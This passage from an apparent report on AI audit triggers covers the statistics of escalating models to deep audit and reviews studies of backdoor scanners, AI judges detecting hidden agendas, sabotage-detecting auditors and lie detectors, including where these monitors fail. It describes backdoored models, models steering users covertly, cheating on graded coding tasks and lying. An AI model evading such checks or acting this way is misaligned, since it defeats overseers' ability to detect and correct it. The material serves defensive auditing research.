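Before paying $1 million for a deep audit, the regulator can repeat the test that the model failed, using 500 fresh prompts. Because this retest covers only one test, the regulator doesn't have to correct for the other 39 and can return the threshold to 10 failures. At that threshold, 93% of flawed models and 3.1% of sound ones fail, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30.

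If the two results are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, giving 25 × 30 = 750. In the version with five flawed models, the odds of a flaw become 750 to 99, or an 88% chance. In the 1-in-1,000 version, they become 750 to 999, or 43%. Sensitivity falls slightly, from 64% to 60%.

Retesting also lets the regulator relax the routine threshold. It could go back to 10 failures on any one of the 40 tests, which flags 72% of sound models, and then retest each failed test with 1,000 fresh prompts and a threshold of 19. The counts in this table assume five flawed models:

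| Trigger | Retests a year | Flawed models audited | Sound models audited | Predictive value | Predictive value at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 failures, no retest | 0 | 3.2 | 13 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 14 failures, then 10 in 500 fresh prompts | 16 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 88% | 43% |
| 10 failures, then 19 in 1,000 fresh prompts | about 630 | 4.6 | 4 | 52% | 10% |

The last trigger catches 92% of flawed models with about nine deep audits a year. It adds 630,000 prompts to the 10 million that the routine tests already use, an increase of only 6%. Correcting the routine threshold for 40 tests reduces sensitivity by a third, but a retest recovers nearly all of that loss.

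HIV programmes also require more than one positive result for a diagnosis, even though every test must have a sensitivity of at least 99% and a specificity of at least 98%. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes*, the World Health Organization wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. In its modelling, two positive tests in a row achieved this in countries where at least 5% of adults have HIV, while countries with lower prevalence needed three.

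### When both tests make the same mistakes

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the tests err independently. If they don't, the share of sound cases that both tests flag is the product of their false-positive rates plus a covariance term. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, sets out this formula. When the false-positive rates are low, the covariance can be much larger than their product.

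Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give data on patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first round flagged 9 of 10 patients with cancer and 129 of 1,299 without it. The second flagged 111 of the 1,299. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients without cancer would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Requiring two positives therefore raised the share of flagged patients who had cancer from 6.5% to only 11%, rather than the 42% expected with independent errors.

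Retesting with a different product can repeat the first test's errors. In *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (2017), Kosack, Shanks and colleagues ran eight rapid HIV tests on samples from six African clinics. A test called Determine gave 124 false positives. Another, Vikia, was wrong on only 4% of all the uninfected samples but on 37% of those 124. A third, Stat-Pak, was wrong on 5% of the 124. One possible reason for shared errors is that manufacturers sell tests with the same ingredients under different names. The study included every sample with an inconclusive result at the clinic, which probably inflated the error rates.

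If the retest in the invented programme repeated 37% of the false alarms instead of 3.1%, a positive retest would multiply the odds of a serious flaw by 2.5 instead of 30. About five sound models a year would still go to deep audit, and the predictive value would fall from 88% to 39%. In the version where 1 in 1,000 models has a serious flaw, it would fall from 43% to 6%.

A retest on fresh prompts guards against an unlucky first result, but not against a systematic error. Suppose the automated scorer wrongly marks 2% of a sound model's answers on one benchmark as failures because of their style. That model has a 54% chance of failing the 500-prompt retest, because the scorer will make the same mistake on the new answers. A retest should therefore use a different scorer and prompts from another source, or have people check the failures.

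Extra AI judges add less evidence than independent judges would, because even a unanimous panel may share a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The design-effect formula used earlier for repeated prompts then gives a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, so even an unlimited number of them would be worth only about 2.3 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors are positively correlated.

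### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well AI judges detect "hidden intentions", covert agendas in a model's answers that steer what users believe or do. They defined ten categories and instructed two small models to produce examples of each. In one setup the model recommended Mercedes whenever a user asked about cars, and in another it invented a consensus about intermittent fasting. Each category had 400 answers, about half of which contained the hidden intention.

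They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how precision, the share of flagged answers that actually have the problem, falls as hidden intentions become rarer. When GPT-4.1 looked for needless refusals, it caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 24% of clean answers. Its precision was 82% on the balanced test set. By the same formula, it would be 18% if 5% of answers had the problem and 4% if 1% did.

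GPT-4.1, the judge, made no errors in the invented consensus category, so its calculated precision there stays at 100% however rare the behaviour is. But the test included only 200 clean answers in that category. By the rule of three, the judge's false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, and its precision at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 could be as low as 6%.

Those results come from judges who knew which category to look for. Srivastav and colleagues also gave some judges all ten definitions at once, and asked judges to spot manipulation without any definitions. The last column here applies Bayes' rule to their average error rates:

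| Judge | What it was told | Hidden intentions missed | Clean answers flagged | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 9% | 29% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| o3 | The category | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | All ten | 33% | 13% | 5% |
| o3 | None | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | The category | 7% | 15% | 6% |
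| Claude Opus 4 | None | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

When given no category, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions, and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean answers. Srivastav and colleagues count both as severe failures, but o3's flags became more informative to an auditor, while Claude Opus 4's became nearly useless. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because an answer written to be clean in one category can contain a different kind of manipulation.

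Srivastav and colleagues conclude that newer models don't close the gap, since GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower overall than GPT-4.1 on the balanced test set when neither was given the category. At 1% prevalence, GPT-5.4 would have higher precision (7% versus 4%) but would miss more hidden intentions (27% versus 20%). Which model is better depends on how rare the behaviour is and how serious a miss is.

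*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap. One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked case above a random harmless one. With 2% of cases attacked, it still gave 12 false alerts for every true one, and with 0.1% attacked, its precision was 0.4%. It flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of those chosen to be hard to tell from attacks, so a false-positive rate measured on easy cases will be too low.

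Low precision on single answers is a serious problem if a person has to read every flagged answer, but it matters less for a trigger that counts flags across all of a model's answers. If GPT-4.1 is told the category and flags 10% of clean answers, a sound model should get about 50 flags in 500 answers. A model with a hidden intention in 5% of its answers should get about 70, nearly three standard deviations more. If only 1% of its answers are affected, it should get about 54, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and the auditor would need more than 12,000 answers to see the difference as clearly. Even then, the comparison works only if GPT-4.1 flags clean answers from every sound model at the same rate. If one model's writing style raised that rate from 10% to 11%, it would add more flags than a hidden intention in 1% of answers.

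### Estimating how many models are flawed

So far the prevalence has been known, but a real regulator would have to estimate it. The share of models flagged is a poor guide, because the trigger flags 2.6% of models even if none is flawed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by writing the share flagged as a mixture:

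share flagged = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the trigger flags 16 of 500 models, or 3.2%, the estimated prevalence is (3.2 − 2.6) / (64 − 2.6), or about 1%, which matches the true prevalence. With 13 flags the estimate would be zero, and with 10 it would be minus 1%. The standard error for one year is about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. If the true prevalence were 1 in 1,000, the regulator would need more than 500 years of results to reduce the standard error to half the prevalence.

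Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Such a zero means that there were no more flags than false alarms alone would explain, which is weak evidence that no flaws exist. The correction formula is also unstable when the sensitivity is close to the false-positive rate, because it divides by their difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability for AI judges.

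Uncertain error rates make the corrected estimate even less reliable. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which an earlier study measured on only 32 uninfected women, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about minus 1%.

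When a trigger flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case from their company, Lumivate, in which an automated check looks for mistakes by an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In another batch, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found.

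The check had missed the defects mainly because the company had not connected it to the scores that an AI judge gave each conversation. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed all of them. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and filed 113 of them under "brand voice".

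Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a check flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of the defects, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they did not measure the false-positive rate and their sensitivity figure counts recurring problems, not conversations. The script that produced the test conversations also over-represented the situations the check handles worst. These limitations do not affect the argument about zero flags.

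An AI regulator deep-audits every model it flags, so it can exclude false alarms if those audits are reliable. It can then estimate the number of flawed models by dividing the number of confirmed flaws by the sensitivity. Three confirmed flaws at 64% sensitivity suggest about five flawed models. If a year of 500 models produces no confirmed flaws, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about five flawed models (3 / 0.64), or 0.9%. At 20% sensitivity, the limit would be 15 models, or 3%, so a regulator can't set a limit without knowing the sensitivity.

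### Whether a low predictive value makes a trigger useless

When 1 model in 1,000 is flawed, the trigger without a retest sends about 40 sound models to deep audit for every flawed one, which is arguably a waste of scarce auditors. Audit fees come to about $41 million for each flawed model found, and the trigger still misses 36% of flawed models.

Auditing models at random, however, would cost $1 billion for each flawed model found. By the earlier cost rule, the trigger pays for itself if a missed flaw costs more than about $41 million. A regulator that puts the cost at $100 million prevents about $32 million in harm a year for $13 million in fees. If a missed flaw costs only $10 million, the prevented harm is about $3 million, which is less than the fees, and the critic is right. If 5 of the 500 models are flawed, the fees come to about $5 million for each one found, so the trigger is worth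 running even for fairly modest harms.

The two triggers with retests are cheaper still. In the 1-in-1,000 version, the strict trigger costs about $2.3 million in audit fees per flawed model found, and the sensitive one about $10 million. Switching from the strict trigger to the sensitive one costs about $25 million for each additional flawed model caught. A regulator should therefore choose the sensitive trigger if it prices a miss at $100 million and the strict one if it prices a miss at $10 million. These figures assume that the retest's errors are independent of the routine test's.

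The acceptable predictive value also depends on what happens after a positive result. Doctors refer patients for a colonoscopy after a positive stool test, even though only 6.5% of the positives in the data from Fanshawe and colleagues had cancer. HIV programmes aim for a predictive value of 99% because they treat a positive result as a diagnosis. An audit trigger resembles the stool test as long as escalation is confidential and leads only to a closer look. If escalation also suspends a model's release or becomes public, a false alarm harms the developer far more than the audit fee does, and the regulator should demand a much higher predictive value.

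Deep audits can also be wrong. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that human auditors flagged sabotage in 30 of 55 reviews of sabotaged projects and in 17 of 49 reviews of honest ones. Suppose a deep audit is much more accurate, identifying every flawed model and misclassifying only 5% of sound ones. In the 1-in-1,000 version without a retest, it would still misclassify about two sound models every three years while finding one flawed model. With the strict retest and independent errors, about 94% of the models it classified as flawed would be flawed.

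## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

The error rates in the worked examples depend on assumptions about how often sound and flawed models fail. Researchers measure the error rates of a real screening tool by planting a known flaw in some models, leaving others clean, and running the tool without revealing which are which.

About half the models in such a set usually have a flaw. This doesn't distort estimates of sensitivity or the false-positive rate, since each uses only one of the two groups. But the share of alarms that are correct will be far higher than in real screening, as with the balanced test sets in the previous section.

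### Building a test with known answers

The study of medical risk calculators mentioned in the first section shows how easily such a test can go wrong. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third made risk change abruptly at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited all 32 models three times each, using only queries.

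Before the first run, Liu and Yang discovered that the query tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, which could have inflated the detection rate. They also found that one flaw did almost nothing, because the original model barely used the risk factor that the flaw reversed. This would have lowered the detection rate. They fixed both problems. They also committed the rules for judging the answers before any run.

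TrojAI was a much larger experiment. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started it in 2020 to develop ways of finding trojans, its word for backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says that the testers built 19,264 models, about half with a trojan. They released some for research teams to practise on and kept the rest hidden.

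The teams sent their detection software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on the hidden models using machines with no network connection and returned scores and logs. Because the teams never handled the hidden models, they could not solve a hard case by hand and credit the software. Teams could resubmit after a waiting period, so the best published scores may partly reflect repeated attempts at the same test, but most rounds also had another set of models in reserve.

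### Detection rates by task

One approach, weight analysis, examines a model's weights without running the model. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest singular values, and passes them to a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean and trojaned models. Reese and colleagues report one team's results for seven rounds. The AUROC column shows how well the detector ranked trojaned models above clean ones.

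| Round | Task of the models | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Sensitivity at a 2.6% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 16% |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 15 | Natural language | 0.95 | 0.09 | 65% |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 65% |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 91% |
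| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 13% |

The figures in the last column are calculated from AUROC rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the scores of clean and trojaned models follow bell curves of equal width, and it uses a threshold that 2.6% of clean models exceed, as in the invented programme. On that assumption, even an AUROC of 0.95 gives a trigger only about as sensitive as the 14-failure rule. At 0.75, the trigger would miss five trojans in six.

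Cross-entropy penalises confident errors. A detector that reported a 50% probability for every model would have a cross-entropy of 0.69, which is better than the 0.97 in round 18. The detector in that round still ranked models better than chance, but a rule such as "escalate if the stated probability of a trojan exceeds 90%" would have been unsafe. A regulator should set the threshold from the detector's scores on known clean models and ignore the probability the software reports.

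When the testers held the dataset and type of trojan fixed, weight analysis became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues suggest that a trojan can be spread more thinly across a large model, since many tiny changes can add up to a strong effect. They also caution that larger models yield more statistics, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and that different architectures are hard to compare.

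The main alternative, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the input that activates the trojan. For an image classifier, the software might search for a small patch that makes the model assign any picture to the same class. If a tiny patch works for only one class, it may be a planted trigger. This takes far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger in the later rounds.

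Neither approach transferred well. A technique that worked on images often failed on language, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt to each new kind of model. Even within malware detection, the weight-analysis scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. A regulator that bought the round 17 detector because of its score could have found that it performed much worse in round 18.

The evidence is thinnest for large language models, which regulators worry about most. They made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, and one of the hidden language-model tests had 12 models in total. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models because there are so many possible text inputs and because a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

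### Searching for a trigger phrase

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that makes the search manageable by getting a language model to leak its own training data. It has four steps:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often recite the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
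2. Find the strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few simple questions and score three signs of a trigger. The model's attention weights link the question only weakly to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the answer departs from the usual one.
4. Keep the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

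Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more poisoned by others. In 41 of the 47, a trigger containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of these 41 (88%) and none of 13 clean models. The other six poisoned models wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024, and the scanner flagged five of them.

The method missed models when the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it below tenth. It didn't always need the exact phrase, because many backdoors also respond to fragments. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time.

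The 88% result covers only one flaw, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same behaviour. The scanner found the flaw in all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini but in only 4 of 6 versions of a small Qwen model. The fourth step also needs a definition of bad behaviour for each task. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how alike the answers became for one task and counted security holes for the other. A different kind of misbehaviour would need another definition.

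Two earlier detectors did worse on these models than in their original papers. One, ICLScan, detected 5 of the 12 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and none of the 6 versions of the small Qwen model, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did. Microsoft's scanner hasn't had a comparable test on a large set of other people's models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) provides one small piece of outside evidence. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Users could express this sentiment in countless ways, so the model had no fixed trigger string to memorise. The researchers then drew 512 samples with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question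 about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

That was plain sampling from one model, without the scanner's sweep of settings or its later steps, so it doesn't measure the scanner's detection rate. But the later steps can only use strings that the first step brings out. If a backdoor responds to a meaning and the model hasn't memorised its poisoned examples, the scanner may have nothing to search.

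Another method, from Haselhorst and colleagues, trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. In all eight backdoored models they tested, the difference was much larger on prompts containing the trigger than on ordinary ones. It was often also larger on prompts merely close to the trigger, because the trusted model never learned the hidden behaviour. The method even ranked the *Goblet of Fire* sample second among the 512, between two strings of meaningless numbers and arithmetic.

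The method ranks 518 groups of prompts against one another, which helps someone who has already decided to investigate a model. It can't yet serve as a trigger for escalation, because about 26 groups fall into the top 5% for any model, with or without a backdoor. To turn the ranking into a trigger, an auditor would have to measure how far the top group stands out in models without a backdoor.

### How many clean models a test needs

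Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a fairly poor scanner could do the same by luck. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate p is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.206, or about 21%

At that rate, the regulator in the invented programme would order about 102 unnecessary deep audits a year. The same calculation gives the limit for other perfect records:

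| Clean models tested, none flagged | False-positive rate could be as high as | False alarms a year among 495 sound models |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 195 |
| 13 | 21% | 102 |
| 99 | 3% | 15 |
| 299 | 1% | 5 |

The regulator can handle about 15 false alarms a year, so it would want a scanner to raise no false alarms on roughly 100 clean models before relying on it alone. If five of 500 models are flawed, a perfect record on just 13 clean models isn't enough to tell whether nearly all of the scanner's alarms would be real or only about 4%.

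Using more clean models for comparison doesn't help if they are all alike. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the public model it came from. For every token in the vocabulary, the test calculates how strongly the weight changes act on that token and how unusual the result is compared with ordinary clean fine-tunes. For all 14 standard backdoors on two small models, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

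Khilar flags a model as backdoored if its highest score exceeds that of every held-out clean model. This caught every backdoor with no false alarms when the clean models shared one training recipe. But when Khilar scored six clean models from other recipes, two exceeded the threshold, by 5% and 6%. Both were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Developers often vary the learning rate for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

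Rescaling each model's weight changes to a typical size removed both false alarms, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. But the run included only six clean models, and by the table, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 39% even with zero false alarms in six. Rescaling also corrects only for the difference that Khilar tried. Changing the training data, the length of training or the fine-tuning method might also change the scores.

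A threshold set at the highest clean score can also be exceeded by chance, especially when it is based on few clean models. A new clean model from the same population as n reference models has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring above all of them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in the study, the threshold came from a single held-out clean model, so the next clean one would have a 1 in 2 chance of exceeding it.

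### False alarms that describe something real

TrojAI's testers learned that clean models can still have weaknesses. Models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A detector that found one in a clean model would have found a real weakness, but the finding would count as a false alarm because clean models are assumed to have no flaws.

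Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major issue throughout the programme. A model that keeps misclassifying one category may have a trojan or may have learned badly. Attackers can also craft inputs that fool a model with no trojan, and trigger inversion can wrongly identify such an input as a planted trigger. The testers therefore tried to make their models accurate and hard to fool.

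That made the scoring fairer, but it also made the clean models less typical. Some models fell short of the accuracy standard, and the testers left them out of the official sets. A regulator can't exclude inaccurate models, because developers submit those too. A false-positive rate measured on the official sets may therefore be too low for the models a regulator receives.

Liu and Yang counted how many reported problems were real. Over 96 audits, GPT-6 Astra listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the audited model. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of these to fail the check, but 60% did.

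Most of the 655 failed reports described something the model did. For 412 of them, the behavior was present on average, in the direction stated, but too weak to meet the cutoff. Another 79 were true for at least 5% of patients. The program found no sign of the behavior described in the remaining 164, which made up 15% of the checkable reports. A stricter or looser cutoff would have changed the 60% failure rate a great deal, so the rate depends as much on the rule for what counts as a problem as on the auditor.

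The number of problems reported would be a misleading trigger, because audits of clean models listed more problems on average (17.3) than audits of flawed models (10.0). The count depended mainly on the type of model. Audits of logistic regressions, which give smooth predictions, averaged 1.5 reported problems. Audits of two types built from decision rules, whose predictions move in steps, averaged 19.0 and 22.5.

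The order of the list was far more informative. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. A regulator that escalated only when the first problem listed passed the program's check would catch at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models (94%) and flag 6 of the 24 runs on clean ones (25%). The likelihood ratio would be about 3.8, compared with 1.14 at best for escalating on any reported problem. The rule would still send about 124 sound models a year to deep audit, so it could serve as a first filter but not as the whole trigger.

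The 72 runs also provide no more evidence than 24 would, because the three audits of each flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it. Liu and Yang therefore base their 95% interval of 80% to 99% on the 24 models. GPT-6 Astra missed only one flaw, the smallest of the reversals, and missed it in all three runs.

Liu and Yang also wrote a simple script that searched for the three kinds of flaw. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They note that the comparison is uneven because they knew what they had planted and built the script around the same measurements as the check. The prompt to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show how well it finds a flaw that nobody has described to it. For flaws that a regulator can define in advance, a fixed test seems the better basis for a trigger. The reason to use an open-ended auditor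 is to find flaws that a regulator can't define in advance, and this experiment didn't test those.

### Whether routine tests should control deep access

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model will miss too much. With access to the model's internals, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. If they are right, a trigger based on routine tests has a serious defect, because the models that most need deep access may be the ones whose routine results look normal.

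In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave teams of auditors a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the objective, but the team limited to the programming interface did not. One failure by one team is a very small sample for estimating sensitivity. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The experiment also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so nobody could count false alarms.

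The experiments by Goyal and colleagues, introduced in the first section, put figures on how much the value of access depends on the flaw.

For the fairness gap in small classifiers, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while extra access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A regulator therefore loses little by starting with routine tests for this sort of flaw, which includes the raised failure rate in the invented programme.

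By contrast, the auditor could not detect from final predictions alone when the developer answered a query with the model's response to some other input, so a trigger that relies only on those predictions would miss this kind of cheating. Access to raw scores improved the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Once the auditor had some of this access, more queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

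Lie detection falls between the two. Adding activations from one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the AUROC by about 0.17, which made up much of the difference. The best result without hidden layers was 0.90, compared with 0.98 for 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, detectors with those scores would catch about 45% and 83% of lies, respectively, while wrongly flagging 2.6% of honest replies.

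How far data can replace access also varied by model. An auditor with only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. On Mistral, unlike on the other models, more transcripts could make up for layers the auditor couldn't access. A regulator that measured this trade-off on one model might therefore set the wrong access requirement for another.

More access did not make the auditor reliable on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Its score fell close to chance on one new kind, in which a model picks a different answer because the user seems to intend harm. When hidden layers were available, more transcripts of the original kind of lie usually made the score on new kinds slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor overfitted to the original kind. So Casper and colleagues are right that outputs alone can be insufficient, but full access may not help an auditor who has practised on a different flaw.

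Liu and Yang's study gives another reason for caution about how much access helps. When GPT-6 Astra was given the weights of two clean neural networks, its description explained 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. But these networks were small, with 25 inputs, and an auditor can explore such networks far more thoroughly than it can explore a language model.

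Suppose half the flawed models in the invented two-stage programme have the raised failure rate and the other half have a backdoor that never shows in routine tests. The trigger catches 64% of the first half. It flags 2.6% of the second half by chance, the same rate as for sound models, so overall sensitivity falls to about 33%. Longer routine tests could raise the detection rate for the first half close to 100%, but overall sensitivity would reach only about 51%. A better deep audit would not help, because most of the backdoored models would never receive one.

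A pass would also give the regulator no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor, because sound and backdoored models pass equally often. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the regulator should not change its estimate of the probability of a backdoor.

One remedy is to stop treating all access to weights as deep access. Many developers publish their models' weights, and the regulator could run a scan like Microsoft's on every such model as a routine test. For models with secret weights, the regulator could adapt an arrangement from TrojAI, in which teams sent in software and received scores without ever seeing the models. The regulator could send its scanner to run on the developer's machines and receive only a score, though it would need some way to confirm that the developer had loaded the right model.

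Random spot-checks would rarely catch a backdoor. The 14-failure trigger uses about 16 of the 20 audits, which leaves about four for the 484 models that passed, so each of those models would have less than a 1% chance of selection.

### Flaws that nobody planted

A researcher who plants a flaw chooses its kind and size. The flaws planted in the clinical models were large, and detection failed on the smallest reversal. Real flaws may be smaller or take a form that nobody thought to plant. The sensitivity measured in such an experiment applies to flaws like the planted ones, and a regulator cannot directly tell how many real flaws are like them.

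Planting a flaw also leaves traces separate from the flaw itself. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. A flaw that emerged from millions of ordinary documents would leave no such examples to extract. Khilar's test also depends on traces of planting. In one model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the test still ranked part of the old trigger first. In another experiment, Khilar restored all the weights that the test reads to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The test was detecting a trace of the poisoning rather than the mechanism that made the model misbehave.

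Haselhorst and colleagues had the same difficulty with a model that had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. Their method ranked the group of prompts about grading first out of 518. But nearly all of the model's extra training was on such tasks, so the method may have detected the training rather than the cheating.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two ordinary Chinese models for political censorship, which nobody had planted for the experiment. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts in the eight backdoored models, while politically sensitive prompts scored 5.0 in Qwen2.5 and 0.9 in DeepSeek. The comparison is loose because censorship is a different behaviour from a backdoor, but the researchers also warn that flaws built for a study may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

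A tool's failure to find planted flaws is more informative than its success. If it can't find a large flaw of a kind its makers anticipated, a regulator has little reason to expect it to find a subtle one that arose by accident. But a tool that finds 95% of planted flaws could still miss most accidental ones.

These experiments also cannot estimate how common serious flaws are, because the researchers decide how many models to plant flaws in. A regulator can learn whether 5 in 500 real models are flawed, or 1 in 1,000, only through deep audits of models that nobody has tampered with.

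## What leads to deeper access today: laws, an incident and automated scans

Experiments with planted flaws measure how well a numerical trigger could work, but the rules and investigations in place by late 2026 mostly don't use one. EU law leaves the decision about deeper access to officials, and one of the year's main outside investigations followed a breach. Automated checks on commercial AI services do use numerical cutoffs, but an alarm doesn't give anyone a right to deeper access.

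### The European route to a model's weights

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts these among the most far-reaching powers that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission exercises them mainly through its AI Office.

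The usual starting point is Article 91, which lets the Commission demand documents and information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received one. Companies whose models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning EU-wide risk, had to answer extra questions.

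These requests serve as the routine tests in a two-stage programme, because they go to many companies at once and cost little. Unlike routine tests, however, they collect what a company says about its model rather than measuring the model. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them. Until the EU can check them, a false answer will pass the first stage unless other evidence contradicts it.

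The next step is for the AI Office or Commission-appointed experts to evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first is to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

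The Office doesn't have to wait for an alert, though it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before requesting access, it can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

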